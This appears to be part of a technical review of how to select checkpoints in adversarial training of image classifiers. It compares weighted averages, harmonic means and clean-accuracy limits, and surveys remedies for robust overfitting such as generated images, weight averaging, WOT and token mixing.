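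Dividing the logits by a constant corrects part of the problem. If each network in the invented example uses the constant that minimizes its average loss, that loss is 0.45 for the earlier network and 0.47 for the later one. The gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.02, so most of it came from the scale of the logits. A developer who wants to select by loss could fit such a constant for each checkpoint on some of the validation images and compare the checkpoints on the rest.

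Another possible correction is to put the two losses on a common scale. Zhao and colleagues do this during training by dividing each of the student's two losses by its initial value and giving more weight to the one that has fallen less. This raised mean accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.87 points compared with fixed equal weights.

Dividing each loss by its value at a reference checkpoint could likewise be used when choosing a checkpoint, but dividing by fixed numbers has the same effect as changing $w$. In the invented example, using the earlier checkpoint as the reference is equivalent to raising $w$ from 0.50 to 0.66, which is still below the break-even weight of 0.80.

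Despite these problems, averaging losses can make sense if the deployed system uses the network's probabilities. If it uses only the predicted class, averaging error rates is closer to the goal.

### Choosing the weights

The main objection to the plain average is that equal weights need a reason. Zhao and colleagues chose them because they treat accuracy and robustness as equally important. That is a reasonable convention for comparing methods, but in deployment equal weights correspond to attacks on half of the inputs, which few systems face.

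A developer can derive the weight from two estimates, the share $q$ of inputs that attackers will alter and the harm $k$ of a mistake on an altered input relative to one on a clean input. The expected harm is proportional to $(1-q)$ times the clean error plus $kq$ times the robust error, so

$$w = \frac{1-q}{1-q+kq}$$

Suppose attackers alter 1% of inputs. If all mistakes do equal harm, $w$ is 0.99, and in Rice and colleagues' main run the last checkpoint is better than the most robust one. If a successful attack does $k = 10$ times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, $w$ falls to 0.91 and the most robust checkpoint is better. The choice changes when $k$ is about 6.

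Both estimates are usually rough, and attackers may strike more often once they find a weakness. But the developer only needs to know whether their weight is above or below the break-even weight. In the main run, any $w$ below 0.94 leads to the same choice. In the run with the cut to 0.008, the break-even weight is 0.48, so close to equal weights that a developer who uses equal weights just because they are customary is choosing the checkpoint arbitrarily.

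The weights in the average also mean little unless the attack is specified. Zhao and colleagues compared B-MTARD with RSLAD, which uses only a robust teacher, on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. B-MTARD's lead in mean accuracy was 5.8 points under Square Attack with only 100 queries, 2.6 points under FGSM and 0.3 points under AutoAttack. A weak attack leaves more of a network's clean accuracy intact, so the mean effectively counts clean accuracy twice.

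An average can't correct for an attack that overstates robustness either. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues gave attacked images entirely separate classes from clean ones, then mapped the predictions back to the original classes. This version of their method scored very well on clean images and under ten-step PGD, so any average of the two scores would have been high, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

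### Networks with no robustness

Another objection is that a network with no robustness can still have a respectable mean. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MobileNet-v2, a small image network, trained in the standard way, scored 93.35% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under AutoAttack. Its mean accuracy was 46.68%, the same as for a network that scores 46.68% on both.

This matters little on CIFAR-10, because the adversarially trained networks in the comparison had means of 61.66% or more. On harder datasets, the equal average can rank a network with no robustness above an adversarially trained one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ordinary MobileNet-v2 had 62.09% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, a mean of 31.05%. The same network trained with TRADES had 43.81% and 12.82%, a mean of 28.32%.

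Within a single run, choosing a checkpoint by the average is riskiest after catastrophic overfitting. In the collapse that Pan recorded on CIFAR-10, the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 58.5% to 45.5%, so the mean would have revealed the failure. But if robust accuracy had been only 5% before the collapse, the mean would have risen even as robust accuracy fell to zero, because clean accuracy gained seven points.

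This objection applies less to the average-loss rule. A non-robust network is often confidently wrong under attack, so its robust loss is very high. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.0001 on a typical attacked image, its loss on that image is 9.2, and no improvement in clean loss could make up for that.

### The harmonic mean

For accuracies, a common reply is to use the harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero:

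$$H = \frac{2\,A_{\text{clean}}\,A_{\text{rob}}}{A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{rob}}}$$

*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) introduced the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy as the Harmonic Robustness Score, and used it to compare network designs trained without adversarial examples. The paper chose the harmonic mean because an ordinary average gives too little weight to a very low score on either measure. One of its networks, designed by automated search, scored 97.03% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 7.09% under PGD. The ordinary mean of these scores is 52.06%, but the harmonic mean is 13.21%. In 2024, Gowda and colleagues defined the Natural-Robustness Ratio with the same formula.

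Using the harmonic mean instead of the ordinary mean can change which network ranks higher. B-MTARD scored 88.20% on clean images and 47.44% on images attacked with AutoAttack, while RSLAD scored 83.99% and 50.98%. B-MTARD has the higher ordinary mean, 67.82% against 67.49%, but RSLAD has the higher harmonic mean, 63.4% against 61.7%.

The reason is that the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score. Taking derivatives shows how much one point of each accuracy is worth:

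$$\frac{\partial H/\partial A_{\text{rob}}}{\partial H/\partial A_{\text{clean}}} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{rob}}}\right)^2$$

At the most robust checkpoint of Rice and colleagues' main run, this ratio is $(86.1/56.8)^2$, or about 2.3. For small changes, the harmonic mean therefore acts like a weighted average with $w$ at about 0.30. The harmonic mean usually selects a more robust checkpoint than the equal average does. In the seven logged runs, it selects the more robust of the two checkpoints six times, compared with four for the equal average. Among the six methods that Gowda and colleagues compiled, it selects the last checkpoint only for distillation with weight averaging.

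But this weighting comes from the formula, not from how often attacks occur or how much harm they do. It also changes with the network. At 85% clean and 25% robust accuracy, one point of robustness would count as much as 11.6 points of clean accuracy. Devaguptapu and colleagues also defined a weighted version, in which a parameter $\beta$ sets the importance of robust accuracy:

$$H_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,A_{\text{clean}}\,A_{\text{rob}}}{\beta^2 A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{rob}}}$$

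A larger $\beta$ gives robust accuracy more weight, and $\beta = 1$ gives the plain harmonic mean. Unlike $w$, $\beta$ doesn't correspond to a share of attacked inputs. If the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible at a known attack rate, the ordinary weighted average is the right score, and the harmonic mean can lead to a worse choice. The harmonic mean makes more sense as a safeguard when nobody can estimate the attack rate and a network with almost no robustness would be unacceptable.

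The harmonic mean also doesn't work for losses, where lower is better. A network with a clean loss of 0.05 and a robust loss of 4 has a harmonic mean loss of about 0.10, which looks excellent because the formula again gives more weight to the smaller number. A developer who selects by loss would need a different safeguard, such as rejecting any checkpoint whose robust accuracy is below a chosen minimum.

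### Checkpoints that no weight selects

Some checkpoints represent a sensible compromise but do not win at any value of $w$. Here is an invented case with three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 54.0% |
| B | 84% | 52.8% |
| C | 87% | 52.0% |

None of the three checkpoints is worse than another on both scores. B has a higher weighted accuracy than A only if $w$ is above 0.375, and than C only if $w$ is below 0.21. No weight meets both conditions, so a developer who tries every value of $w$ will select A at some values and C at others, but never B. On a plot of clean against robust accuracy, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted average can select only points on the outer edge of such a plot.

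The same thing happens with measured scores. Zhao and colleagues trained their student network with several settings of the parameter that controls how strongly B-MTARD rebalances its two losses. One of the resulting networks had 88.20% clean accuracy and 51.68% PGD accuracy, a second had 88.51% and 50.24%, and a third had 89.10% and 50.01%. Neither of the other two beats the second on both scores, but no weighted average of the scores selects it.

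A developer who wants to minimise expected mistakes loses nothing by missing B, because at every attack rate either A or C makes fewer mistakes than B. The developer could also combine A and C by choosing between them at random for each input, as Pinot and colleagues did with their two classifiers. Using A 60% of the time would give 84% clean accuracy, the same as B. Robust accuracy would be at least 53.2%, as long as the attacker cannot predict which network will answer. The drawbacks are that the developer must store two networks and that the same input can get different answers on different attempts.

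The objection matters more when the requirement is a fixed limit. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), for example, selects the most robust checkpoint whose loss of clean accuracy stays within a set limit. If a system must classify at least 83% of clean images correctly, A fails the requirement, and B is the best single checkpoint because it is more robust than C, even though no weighted average would have selected it.

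## Choosing the most robust checkpoint within a limit on lost clean accuracy

A developer who has a firm requirement for clean accuracy can build it into the selection rule. Before training, the developer decides how many points of clean accuracy the network may lose. The rule discards every checkpoint that loses more and keeps the most robust of the rest. With a reference accuracy $A_0$ and a limit of $b$ points, it picks the epoch

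$$\hat t = \arg\max_{t\,:\,A_0 - A_{\text{clean}}(t)\, \le\, b} A_{\text{rob}}(t)$$

with all the accuracies measured on validation images.

A five-point limit on lost clean accuracy can be strict or have no effect, depending on the accuracy it is measured from. In fine-tuning, the obvious reference is the pretrained model's clean accuracy. A model trained from scratch has no such reference, but the loss can be measured from an ordinary network or from the most accurate checkpoint of the same run. In Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' robust network was about eight points less accurate than the ordinary one, so a five-point limit would exclude it. In Rice and colleagues' seven logged runs, the most robust checkpoint was at most 3.3 points less accurate than the most accurate one, so a five-point limit would not have changed the choice, but a two-point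 limit would have excluded the most robust checkpoint in four runs.

Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) used an early version of the rule to choose training settings in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, which dealt with random noise rather than attacks. They kept the most robust model that reached a minimum clean accuracy, or the most accurate model if none did. Their robustness score was the average accuracy on noisy images minus the accuracy on clean ones. A network that ignores its input scores zero, better than almost any useful network, so the score is meaningful only with the minimum. They checked the minimum on test data, which biases the final clean accuracy slightly upward.

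### Efficient checkpoints

A checkpoint is efficient if no other checkpoint is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on one. Discarding the others loses nothing, since each has a better alternative. In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained network with 90% clean accuracy and no robustness, and validates it five times.

| Epoch | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Robust accuracy | Efficient |
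|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 1 | 30% | yes |
| 6 | 86% | 4 | 33% | yes |
| 9 | 85% | 5 | 32% | no, epoch 6 is better on both |
| 12 | 84% | 6 | 44% | yes |
| 15 | 80% | 10 | 48% | yes |

With a limit of five points, epochs 3, 6 and 9 remain, and the rule selects epoch 6, the most robust of the three. No weighted sum of clean and robust accuracy would select epoch 6, because it beats epoch 3 only if the weight on clean accuracy is below 0.50 and beats epoch 12 only if that weight is above 0.85.

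A limit can select any efficient checkpoint if it equals exactly the clean accuracy that checkpoint loses. Any other checkpoint within that limit is at least as accurate, so if it were also more robust, the selected checkpoint would not be efficient. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) state the general result for problems with several competing goals in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, where the problem is the design of mechanical structures. In the example, limits of 1, 4, 6 and 10 points select epochs 3, 6, 12 and 15.

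The rule doesn't count clean accuracy above the minimum, so a tiny difference in robustness can decide the choice, as it can when selecting by robustness alone. A developer can avoid this by treating nearly equal robust accuracies as ties and choosing the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy among them. The rule also excludes checkpoints just beyond the limit, even if they are much more robust. In the invented example, allowing a loss of six points instead of five would raise robust accuracy from 33% to 44%.

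A strict limit may also exclude every checkpoint. De Weer and colleagues consider this a more serious drawback of such constraints, and it happened in the main study of the rule.

### A test in visual place recognition

Visual place recognition estimates a camera's location by finding similar photographs with known locations in a database. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and ranks the database photographs by how close their descriptors are to the query's. Top-1 recall is the share of queries for which the top-ranked photograph was taken near the query's location, normally within 25 metres. Robust recall is the same share after an attacker has altered the queries.

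In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara fine-tuned two published models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. Before fine-tuning, an attack with a radius of 1/255 cut both models' top-1 recall to 0.2% or less on every test set. Every three epochs, the researchers measured clean recall on 2,000 validation queries, along with recall under ten-step PGD at 2/255 and 4/255. They used the average of the two recall scores under attack as the robust score.

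The limit on lost clean recall was set at five points before any experiment. Fine-tuning on clean images alone changed recall by much less than this, while earlier defences for image retrieval had lost about 15 to 26 points. If no trained checkpoint stayed within the limit, the selection rule returned the pretrained model.

Their method adds an anchor, a penalty on the distance between the fine-tuned model's descriptor of an attacked photograph and the frozen pretrained model's descriptor of the clean original. The anchor trains the model to undo the effect of the attack and also keeps its behaviour on clean photographs close to that of the pretrained model.

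The table gives the best robust score, in per cent, that each method reached on the validation queries within different limits on lost clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training uses the same attack and training schedule, but it has no anchor and uses a simpler ranking loss.

| Limit on lost clean recall | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, anchored | BoQ, plain | BoQ, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
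| 5 points | 0 | 47.3 | 0 | 55.3 |
| 10 points | 21.7 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| No limit | 56.1 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

Plain adversarial training lost 9.5 points on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ within three epochs, and it never produced a checkpoint within the five-point limit. The rule therefore returned the unmodified models, which have no robustness. This is a reasonable result if the limit is firm, because it shows that the training method cannot meet it. But a developer who doesn't check which model the rule returned could deploy an undefended one by mistake. Plain adversarial training overtook the anchored method only after losing 14.3 points on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ.

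The study is better evidence for the anchor than for the selection rule. The anchored checkpoints in the table lost 4.6 and 4.7 points and were also the most robust of their runs, so choosing by robustness alone would have picked the same ones. With one random seed, the most robust anchored checkpoint was 0.4 points outside the limit, or eight queries out of 2,000. The comparison at the five-point limit may also favour the anchored method, because Kira and colleagues tuned its settings by the robust score within that limit but tried only two learning rates for plain adversarial training.

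These results come from image retrieval and from fine-tuning, so they may not carry over to classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. A fine-tuned model starts with high clean accuracy and loses some of it as it becomes robust, whereas a network trained from scratch at first improves in both clean accuracy and robustness. Most of the evidence also comes from single runs. BoQ had one random seed, and only SuperVLAD had a second for the anchored method.

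### When the limit fails on new data

The five-point limit held on the validation queries but not on most of the test sets. The table shows how many points of clean recall the anchored models lost relative to the pretrained ones. The last column shows how many points SuperVLAD lost when Kira and colleagues fine-tuned it without attacks.

| Test set | SuperVLAD, anchored | BoQ, anchored | SuperVLAD, clean fine-tuning |
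|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| MSLS | 9.4 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Nordland | 17.0 | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| SPED | 21.1 | 23.6 | 1.8 |

Clean accuracy fell by 17 to 24 points on Nordland and SPED, which contain large changes in season and lighting that are far from the training data. Even on MSLS, which comes from the same collection as the validation queries but shows different cities, the loss was nearly twice the permitted amount. Clean fine-tuning accounts for a good part of the loss on Nordland but very little on SPED, so most of the loss came with the gain in robustness. Plain adversarial training lost even more on these two sets, 27 to 41 points at its most robust checkpoints.

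A similar problem appears in domain generalisation, which trains a network on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, for use on a kind that was not in the training data. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy and choose the one with the most reliable probabilities. They trace the idea to Wald and colleagues (2021), who considered only models above an accuracy threshold and picked the one with the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy.

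The accuracy limit is essential in this setting. When Liu and colleagues used that gap alone, they selected the network from before the first training step in about 95% of the runs on one dataset, with an accuracy of around 2%. This can happen because a network that is rarely right can still have reliable probabilities if its confidence is low.

With the half-point limit, the selected checkpoints were on average 0.2 points more accurate on the unseen kind of image than those chosen by validation accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual runs varied far more, and in 76 of 540 the selected checkpoint was at least one point less accurate on the unseen images, despite the limit.

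Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on validation data from the training domains can always find the most accurate checkpoint for an unrestricted new domain. Suppose two checkpoints classify an image differently, and the new domain consists only of that image. Either checkpoint could be the right choice, depending on the image's true label, and there is no way to tell which from the validation data. They do give a guarantee for new images that resemble the validation images, but it is loose. With 200 checkpoints, 1,000 images from one domain and 95% confidence, it allows a loss of about 13 points beyond the limit.

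Kira and colleagues recommend measuring the clean loss on images from the place where the system will operate, instead of relying on the validation limit. The developer can then apply the limit to that measurement. If the system will face several conditions, such as summer and winter, the developer could require every condition to stay within the limit, so that a small loss in one cannot offset a large loss in another. Kira and colleagues also suggest training the anchor on unlabelled images from the new setting, but have not tested this.

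### Who should set the limit

The acceptable loss of clean accuracy depends on facts about the deployed system that are not in its training data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack would do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. The person responsible for the system is therefore better placed to set the limit than the person training the network. A limit is also easier to discuss than a weight, because people often find target levels easier to interpret than abstract weights, as *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) notes in a review of methods for balancing competing goals.

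People also learn what they want by seeing what is possible, which is an argument against fixing the limit too early. Someone who asks for a loss of at most five points of clean accuracy may change their mind on learning that losing a sixth would add eleven points of robustness. But a researcher who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose the value that makes a new method look best.

Fixing the limit in advance is safer when comparing training methods. Someone choosing a checkpoint for deployment can look at the validation scores before setting a limit, then test the selected checkpoint once on fresh data. A hard limit suits a firm requirement, such as a contractual minimum of 85% clean accuracy. If the concern is the total harm from errors, a weighted average of error rates is a better guide.

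A selection rule can set limits on more than one score. *ORBITAL* (2026), which compresses networks that interpret brain signals, sets separate limits on the loss of clean accuracy and the loss of robustness, then picks the smallest network that meets both. It also keeps every efficient candidate, so a user with different priorities can choose another later.

### Publishing the whole curve

Researchers can leave the choice to their readers by publishing the clean and robust accuracy of every efficient checkpoint. Kira and colleagues plot both scores for every validated epoch, so a reader who can accept a loss of 15 points can see that plain adversarial training is the better option on the validation queries. This takes little extra work because the developer has already measured both scores. To save storage, the developer can compare each new checkpoint with the saved ones and keep only the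 efficient ones, which include the most robust checkpoint for every possible limit.

Curves are also useful for comparing methods that have an adjustable setting, because a comparison at a single setting can't show how the methods differ across a range. *Closing the Gap* (2023) compares defences by varying a parameter of each one and plotting the efficient combinations of clean and robust accuracy. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. Its method limits how far the encoder's output for a clean image may move from the pretrained encoder's output. Across a range of limits, this method gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than a fixed penalty on the same movement did across a range of weights.

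A line between two plotted points may not show trade-offs that a developer can achieve. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019) draws its curves by training networks with different weightings of clean and adversarial loss and joining the results. Weighted sums can miss efficient points, so the real options between two joined points may be worse than the line. Blending two networks won't necessarily achieve the trade-offs in between either. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) connected the weights of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one by a path along which clean loss stayed low. Robust loss peaked along the path, so some of the networks between the two were less robust than either.

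## Training methods that close the gap between the best and the last checkpoint

A developer can keep the last checkpoint if it is about as robust and as accurate as any other in the run. With adversarial weight perturbation, ReBAT and the weight-perturbing version of minimum-loss-constrained training, the last checkpoint's robust accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best checkpoint's. Large amounts of extra training data also close the gap, and weight averaging sometimes does, but classical regularisation mostly does not.

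### Regularisation and augmentation

Rice and colleagues tried five standard remedies for overfitting on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer ResNet. L1 and L2 regularisation penalise the absolute and squared size of the weights, respectively (L2 regularisation is the usual weight decay). Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup blends training images. Robust self-training adds 500,000 pseudo-labelled images to the training set.

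These results are accuracies in per cent, converted from errors. "Best" is the most robust checkpoint, and "last" is the average of the final five epochs.

| Method | Clean, best | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 regularisation | 84.6 | 84.1 | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| L2 regularisation | 85.1 | 84.3 | 53.6 | 44.8 or 48.6 |
| Cutout | 83.6 | 83.2 | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 81.0 | 76.7 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
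| Pseudo-labelled data | 82.8 | 77.0 | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Early stopping without any of these remedies gave 53.1% robust accuracy, and none of the five reached that figure at the end of training.

The L2 row has two values because the paper reports two different final robust errors. The main table gives 55.2% and mistakenly repeats 55.2 as the difference from the best error, 46.4%, when the actual difference is 8.8 points. The appendix gives that 8.8-point difference, but next to a final error of 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0. The lower error is more consistent with Rice and colleagues' description of L2 as the better of the two penalties, because L1 ended at 53.0%.

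A penalty removed the gap between the best and the last checkpoint only when it was strong enough to lower robustness throughout training. Robust overfitting occurred with cutout at every patch size from 2 to 20 pixels, though larger patches reduced it.

Rice and colleagues judged the remedies by robustness, but some may also improve accuracy on clean images. At its most robust checkpoint, the L2 run was 3.3 points more accurate on clean images than plain early stopping (81.8%), and slightly more robust. The L1 and cutout runs also had higher clean accuracy at their most robust checkpoints. Clean accuracy can change by a point or more between epochs, so part of these gains may be due to chance, but stronger weight decay combined with early stopping looks better on both measures than early stopping alone.

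With pseudo-labelled data, the choice of checkpoint still mattered because robustness fluctuated so much from epoch to epoch. Clean accuracy also fluctuated, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points over the last five epochs. The most robust checkpoint was about six points more accurate on clean images than the average over those epochs. Half of every batch came from the pseudo-labelled images, so each epoch took twice as much computation.

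### Generated images

Extra images can also come from a generator. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model, which creates images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, and it generated each image for a chosen class, so every image came with a label.

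They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with TRADES. In the runs with 20 million generated images, 20% of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and 80% from the generator. An epoch was still 50,000 images in total, so it took no longer than before. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and "best" is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on validation images.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
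|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 86 | 84.41 | 82.18 | 54.57 | 44.89 |
| none | 800 | 88 | 83.60 | 82.15 | 53.13 | 44.58 |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 91.27 | 91.45 | 63.69 | 63.84 |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 92.08 | 92.14 | 65.66 | 65.63 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 92.51 | 92.61 | 67.14 | 67.10 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 92.58 | 92.54 | 67.31 | 67.30 |

Without generated images, the network's last checkpoint was nine to ten points less robust than its best one and also had lower clean accuracy. With generated images, the two checkpoints performed practically the same. Their differences were about as large as those between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 0.15 points for clean accuracy and 0.12 points for robust accuracy in a similar set-up.

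Longer training also became useful. Increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.1 points, although most of the gain came before epoch 1,600.

Generated images reduce robust overfitting partly because the network rarely sees the same one twice. A 400-epoch run draws 16 million of them, fewer than the 20 million available. The network also sees each original photograph only 80 times, instead of the 400 times it would without generated images. But in the 2,400-epoch run, it saw each original about 480 times and still did not overfit, so fewer repetitions of the originals can't be the whole explanation. The generated images themselves must limit memorisation, presumably because the network cannot draw intricate boundaries around single photographs and still classify millions of similar images correctly.

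Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images and trained for 400 epochs in every run. The clean column marked "highest" gives the best clean accuracy reached at any epoch.

| Generated images | Most robust epoch | Clean, highest | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 84.55 | 82.59 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 86.15 | 85.47 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
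| 100,000 | 274 | 88.20 | 87.47 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 89.71 | 89.48 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 90.76 | 90.58 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 50 million | 395 | 91.24 | 91.15 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

With 500,000 or more generated images, the last checkpoint was within a quarter of a percentage point of the run's highest clean accuracy and its highest robust accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, the best average of clean and robust accuracy, or the best robust accuracy within a limit on lost clean accuracy would then give nearly the same network.

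Robustness depends on the quality of the generated images. A network trained on a million images scored 57.78% under AutoAttack when the generator took five denoising steps, which produced poor images, and 63.35% when it took 20. Harder datasets need a better generator. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 23.40% with a generator trained only on that dataset and 31.30% with one trained on the full ImageNet. Adding cutout or four other kinds of augmentation to the generated CIFAR-10 images did not improve robustness.

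### Averaging the weights

An exponential moving average keeps a second copy of the network, with weights $\varphi$, and moves it slightly towards the trained weights $\theta$ after each step:

$$\varphi_t = \tau\,\varphi_{t-1} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_t$$

The developer uses the averaged weights $\varphi$ for predictions, while training continues on $\theta$. With $\tau = 0.995$, the newest weights make up 0.5% of the average and those from 200 steps ago about 0.18%, so the average covers roughly the last 200 steps.

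Averaging steadies the network because each training step depends on a random batch, so the weights jitter around their general direction of movement. If the jitter were independent from step to step, averaging with $\tau = 0.995$ would reduce its standard deviation by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{1+\tau}} \approx 0.05$$

In practice, the reduction is smaller because neighbouring steps are correlated. The average also can't remove a steady drift. If the trained weights gradually move towards memorising the training images, the average moves the same way, about 200 steps behind.

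This may explain why a moving average alone often fails to prevent robust overfitting. In the ReBAT paper's tests, it still left a drop of six points. Wang and colleagues list a moving average with $\tau = 0.995$ among their general settings, so their loss of nine to ten points without generated images apparently happened despite it. At their batch size of 2,048, the roughly 200 steps it averages over span only about eight epochs, while the decline lasted for hundreds.

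Stochastic weight averaging instead gives equal weight to every copy saved since a chosen starting point. If averaging starts at epoch 100, the saved copies have a mean age of 50 epochs by epoch 200, so the average changes much more slowly. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) tested this method on CIFAR-10, starting after the first learning-rate cut. The drop under AutoAttack shrank from 5.54 points to 0.32 for an 18-layer ResNet, and from 4.99 to 1.13 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

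The result depends on when averaging starts, however. On SVHN, the same procedure ended with 40.24% robust accuracy, compared with 45.72% for early stopping. Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting on SVHN begins before the first learning-rate cut, so the average probably included only networks that had already overfitted.

A moving-average network can also serve as a teacher during training. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, penalises the trained network when its predictions on attacked images differ from the teacher's predictions on the clean originals. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.79 points. ReBAT's bootstrapped loss is similar but gives both networks the attacked images. Choosing the strength of the penalty again involves a compromise. In a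 preliminary test with the network as its own teacher, the version with the smallest gap between training and test robustness also had the lowest clean accuracy.

### Reweighting the training trajectory

*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* goes further by learning how much of each recent change in the weights to keep. From epoch 100, the method, called Weighted Optimization Trajectories (WOT), records how far the weights move in each of four stretches of 400 training steps. It then rebuilds the network as

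$$\tilde w = w + \alpha_1\,\Delta w_1 + \alpha_2\,\Delta w_2 + \alpha_3\,\Delta w_3 + \alpha_4\,\Delta w_4$$

where $w$ is the starting point, $\Delta w_i$ is the change during stretch $i$, and each $\alpha_i$ is between 0 and 1. WOT chooses the $\alpha_i$ by gradient descent to minimise the robust loss on 1,000 held-out images, and training continues from $\tilde w$. Setting all four to 1 accepts everything training did. Setting the first two to 1 and the others to 0 returns to the checkpoint halfway through, so ordinary checkpoint selection is a special case. A block-wise version learns separate values for different parts of the network.

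The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, with the best checkpoint again chosen by PGD on validation images.

| Network and method | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard PGD | 81.33 | 84.40 | 48.02 | 42.48 |
| ResNet-18, stochastic weight averaging | 84.19 | 85.23 | 48.93 | 48.61 |
| ResNet-18, block-wise WOT | 83.84 | 83.83 | 48.90 | 48.96 |
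| Wide ResNet, standard PGD | 85.74 | 86.34 | 51.77 | 46.78 |
| Wide ResNet, stochastic weight averaging | 87.14 | 88.45 | 53.38 | 52.25 |
| Wide ResNet, block-wise WOT | 83.46 | 85.50 | 52.23 | 53.89 |

WOT removes the late decline, but plain averaging is competitive on CIFAR-10. On the smaller network, the last WOT checkpoint was 0.35 points more robust than the last averaged one and 1.4 points less accurate on clean images. On the larger network, it was 1.6 points more robust and three points less accurate. WOT's advantage is much clearer on SVHN, where it reached 51.83% under AutoAttack, compared with 40.24% for averaging.

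WOT seems to work partly as automatic early stopping. The average of its learned $\alpha$ values fell close to zero after about epoch 150 on the smaller network and epoch 100 on the larger one. From then on, WOT discarded nearly every change from training, so the network could hardly overfit.

WOT's benefit depends on learning the $\alpha$ values from held-out images. When WOT learned them from training images instead, final robust accuracy on the smaller network was 41.02%, lower than for standard training. Because the held-out images help determine the weights, they are no longer a fair test, so a developer who wants to compare checkpoints needs a second validation set.

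### Mixing clean and adversarial weights

A developer can train two sets of weights and mix them instead of looking for one checkpoint that balances clean and robust accuracy, but this fails if the networks were trained separately. *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) blended the weights of an ordinary vision transformer with those of an adversarially trained one, and both clean and robust accuracy dropped as soon as the blend contained some of each.

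Mixing works when the two networks share almost everything. The transformer receives each image together with a classification token, a list of 768 learned numbers that influences how it processes the image. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one token on clean images and another on attacked ones, with the other 86 million weights in common. After training, they used the token

$$\beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}$$

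where $\beta$ is the mixing weight. Moving $\beta$ from 0 to 1 shifted the network smoothly from robust to accurate. These are accuracies in per cent on ImageNet, with a radius of 4/255 and 40-step PGD:

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.64 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both kinds of image, one token | 82.37 | 0 |
| Two tokens, clean token | 83.56 | 0.01 |
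| Two tokens, adversarial token | 77.69 | 49.87 |

A developer could choose $\beta$ on validation images with the same rules used for checkpoints, such as picking the most robust mixture within a limit on lost clean accuracy. Changing the balance later would not require retraining. The second token matters because a fully shared network trained on the average of clean and robust loss had no robustness (third row).

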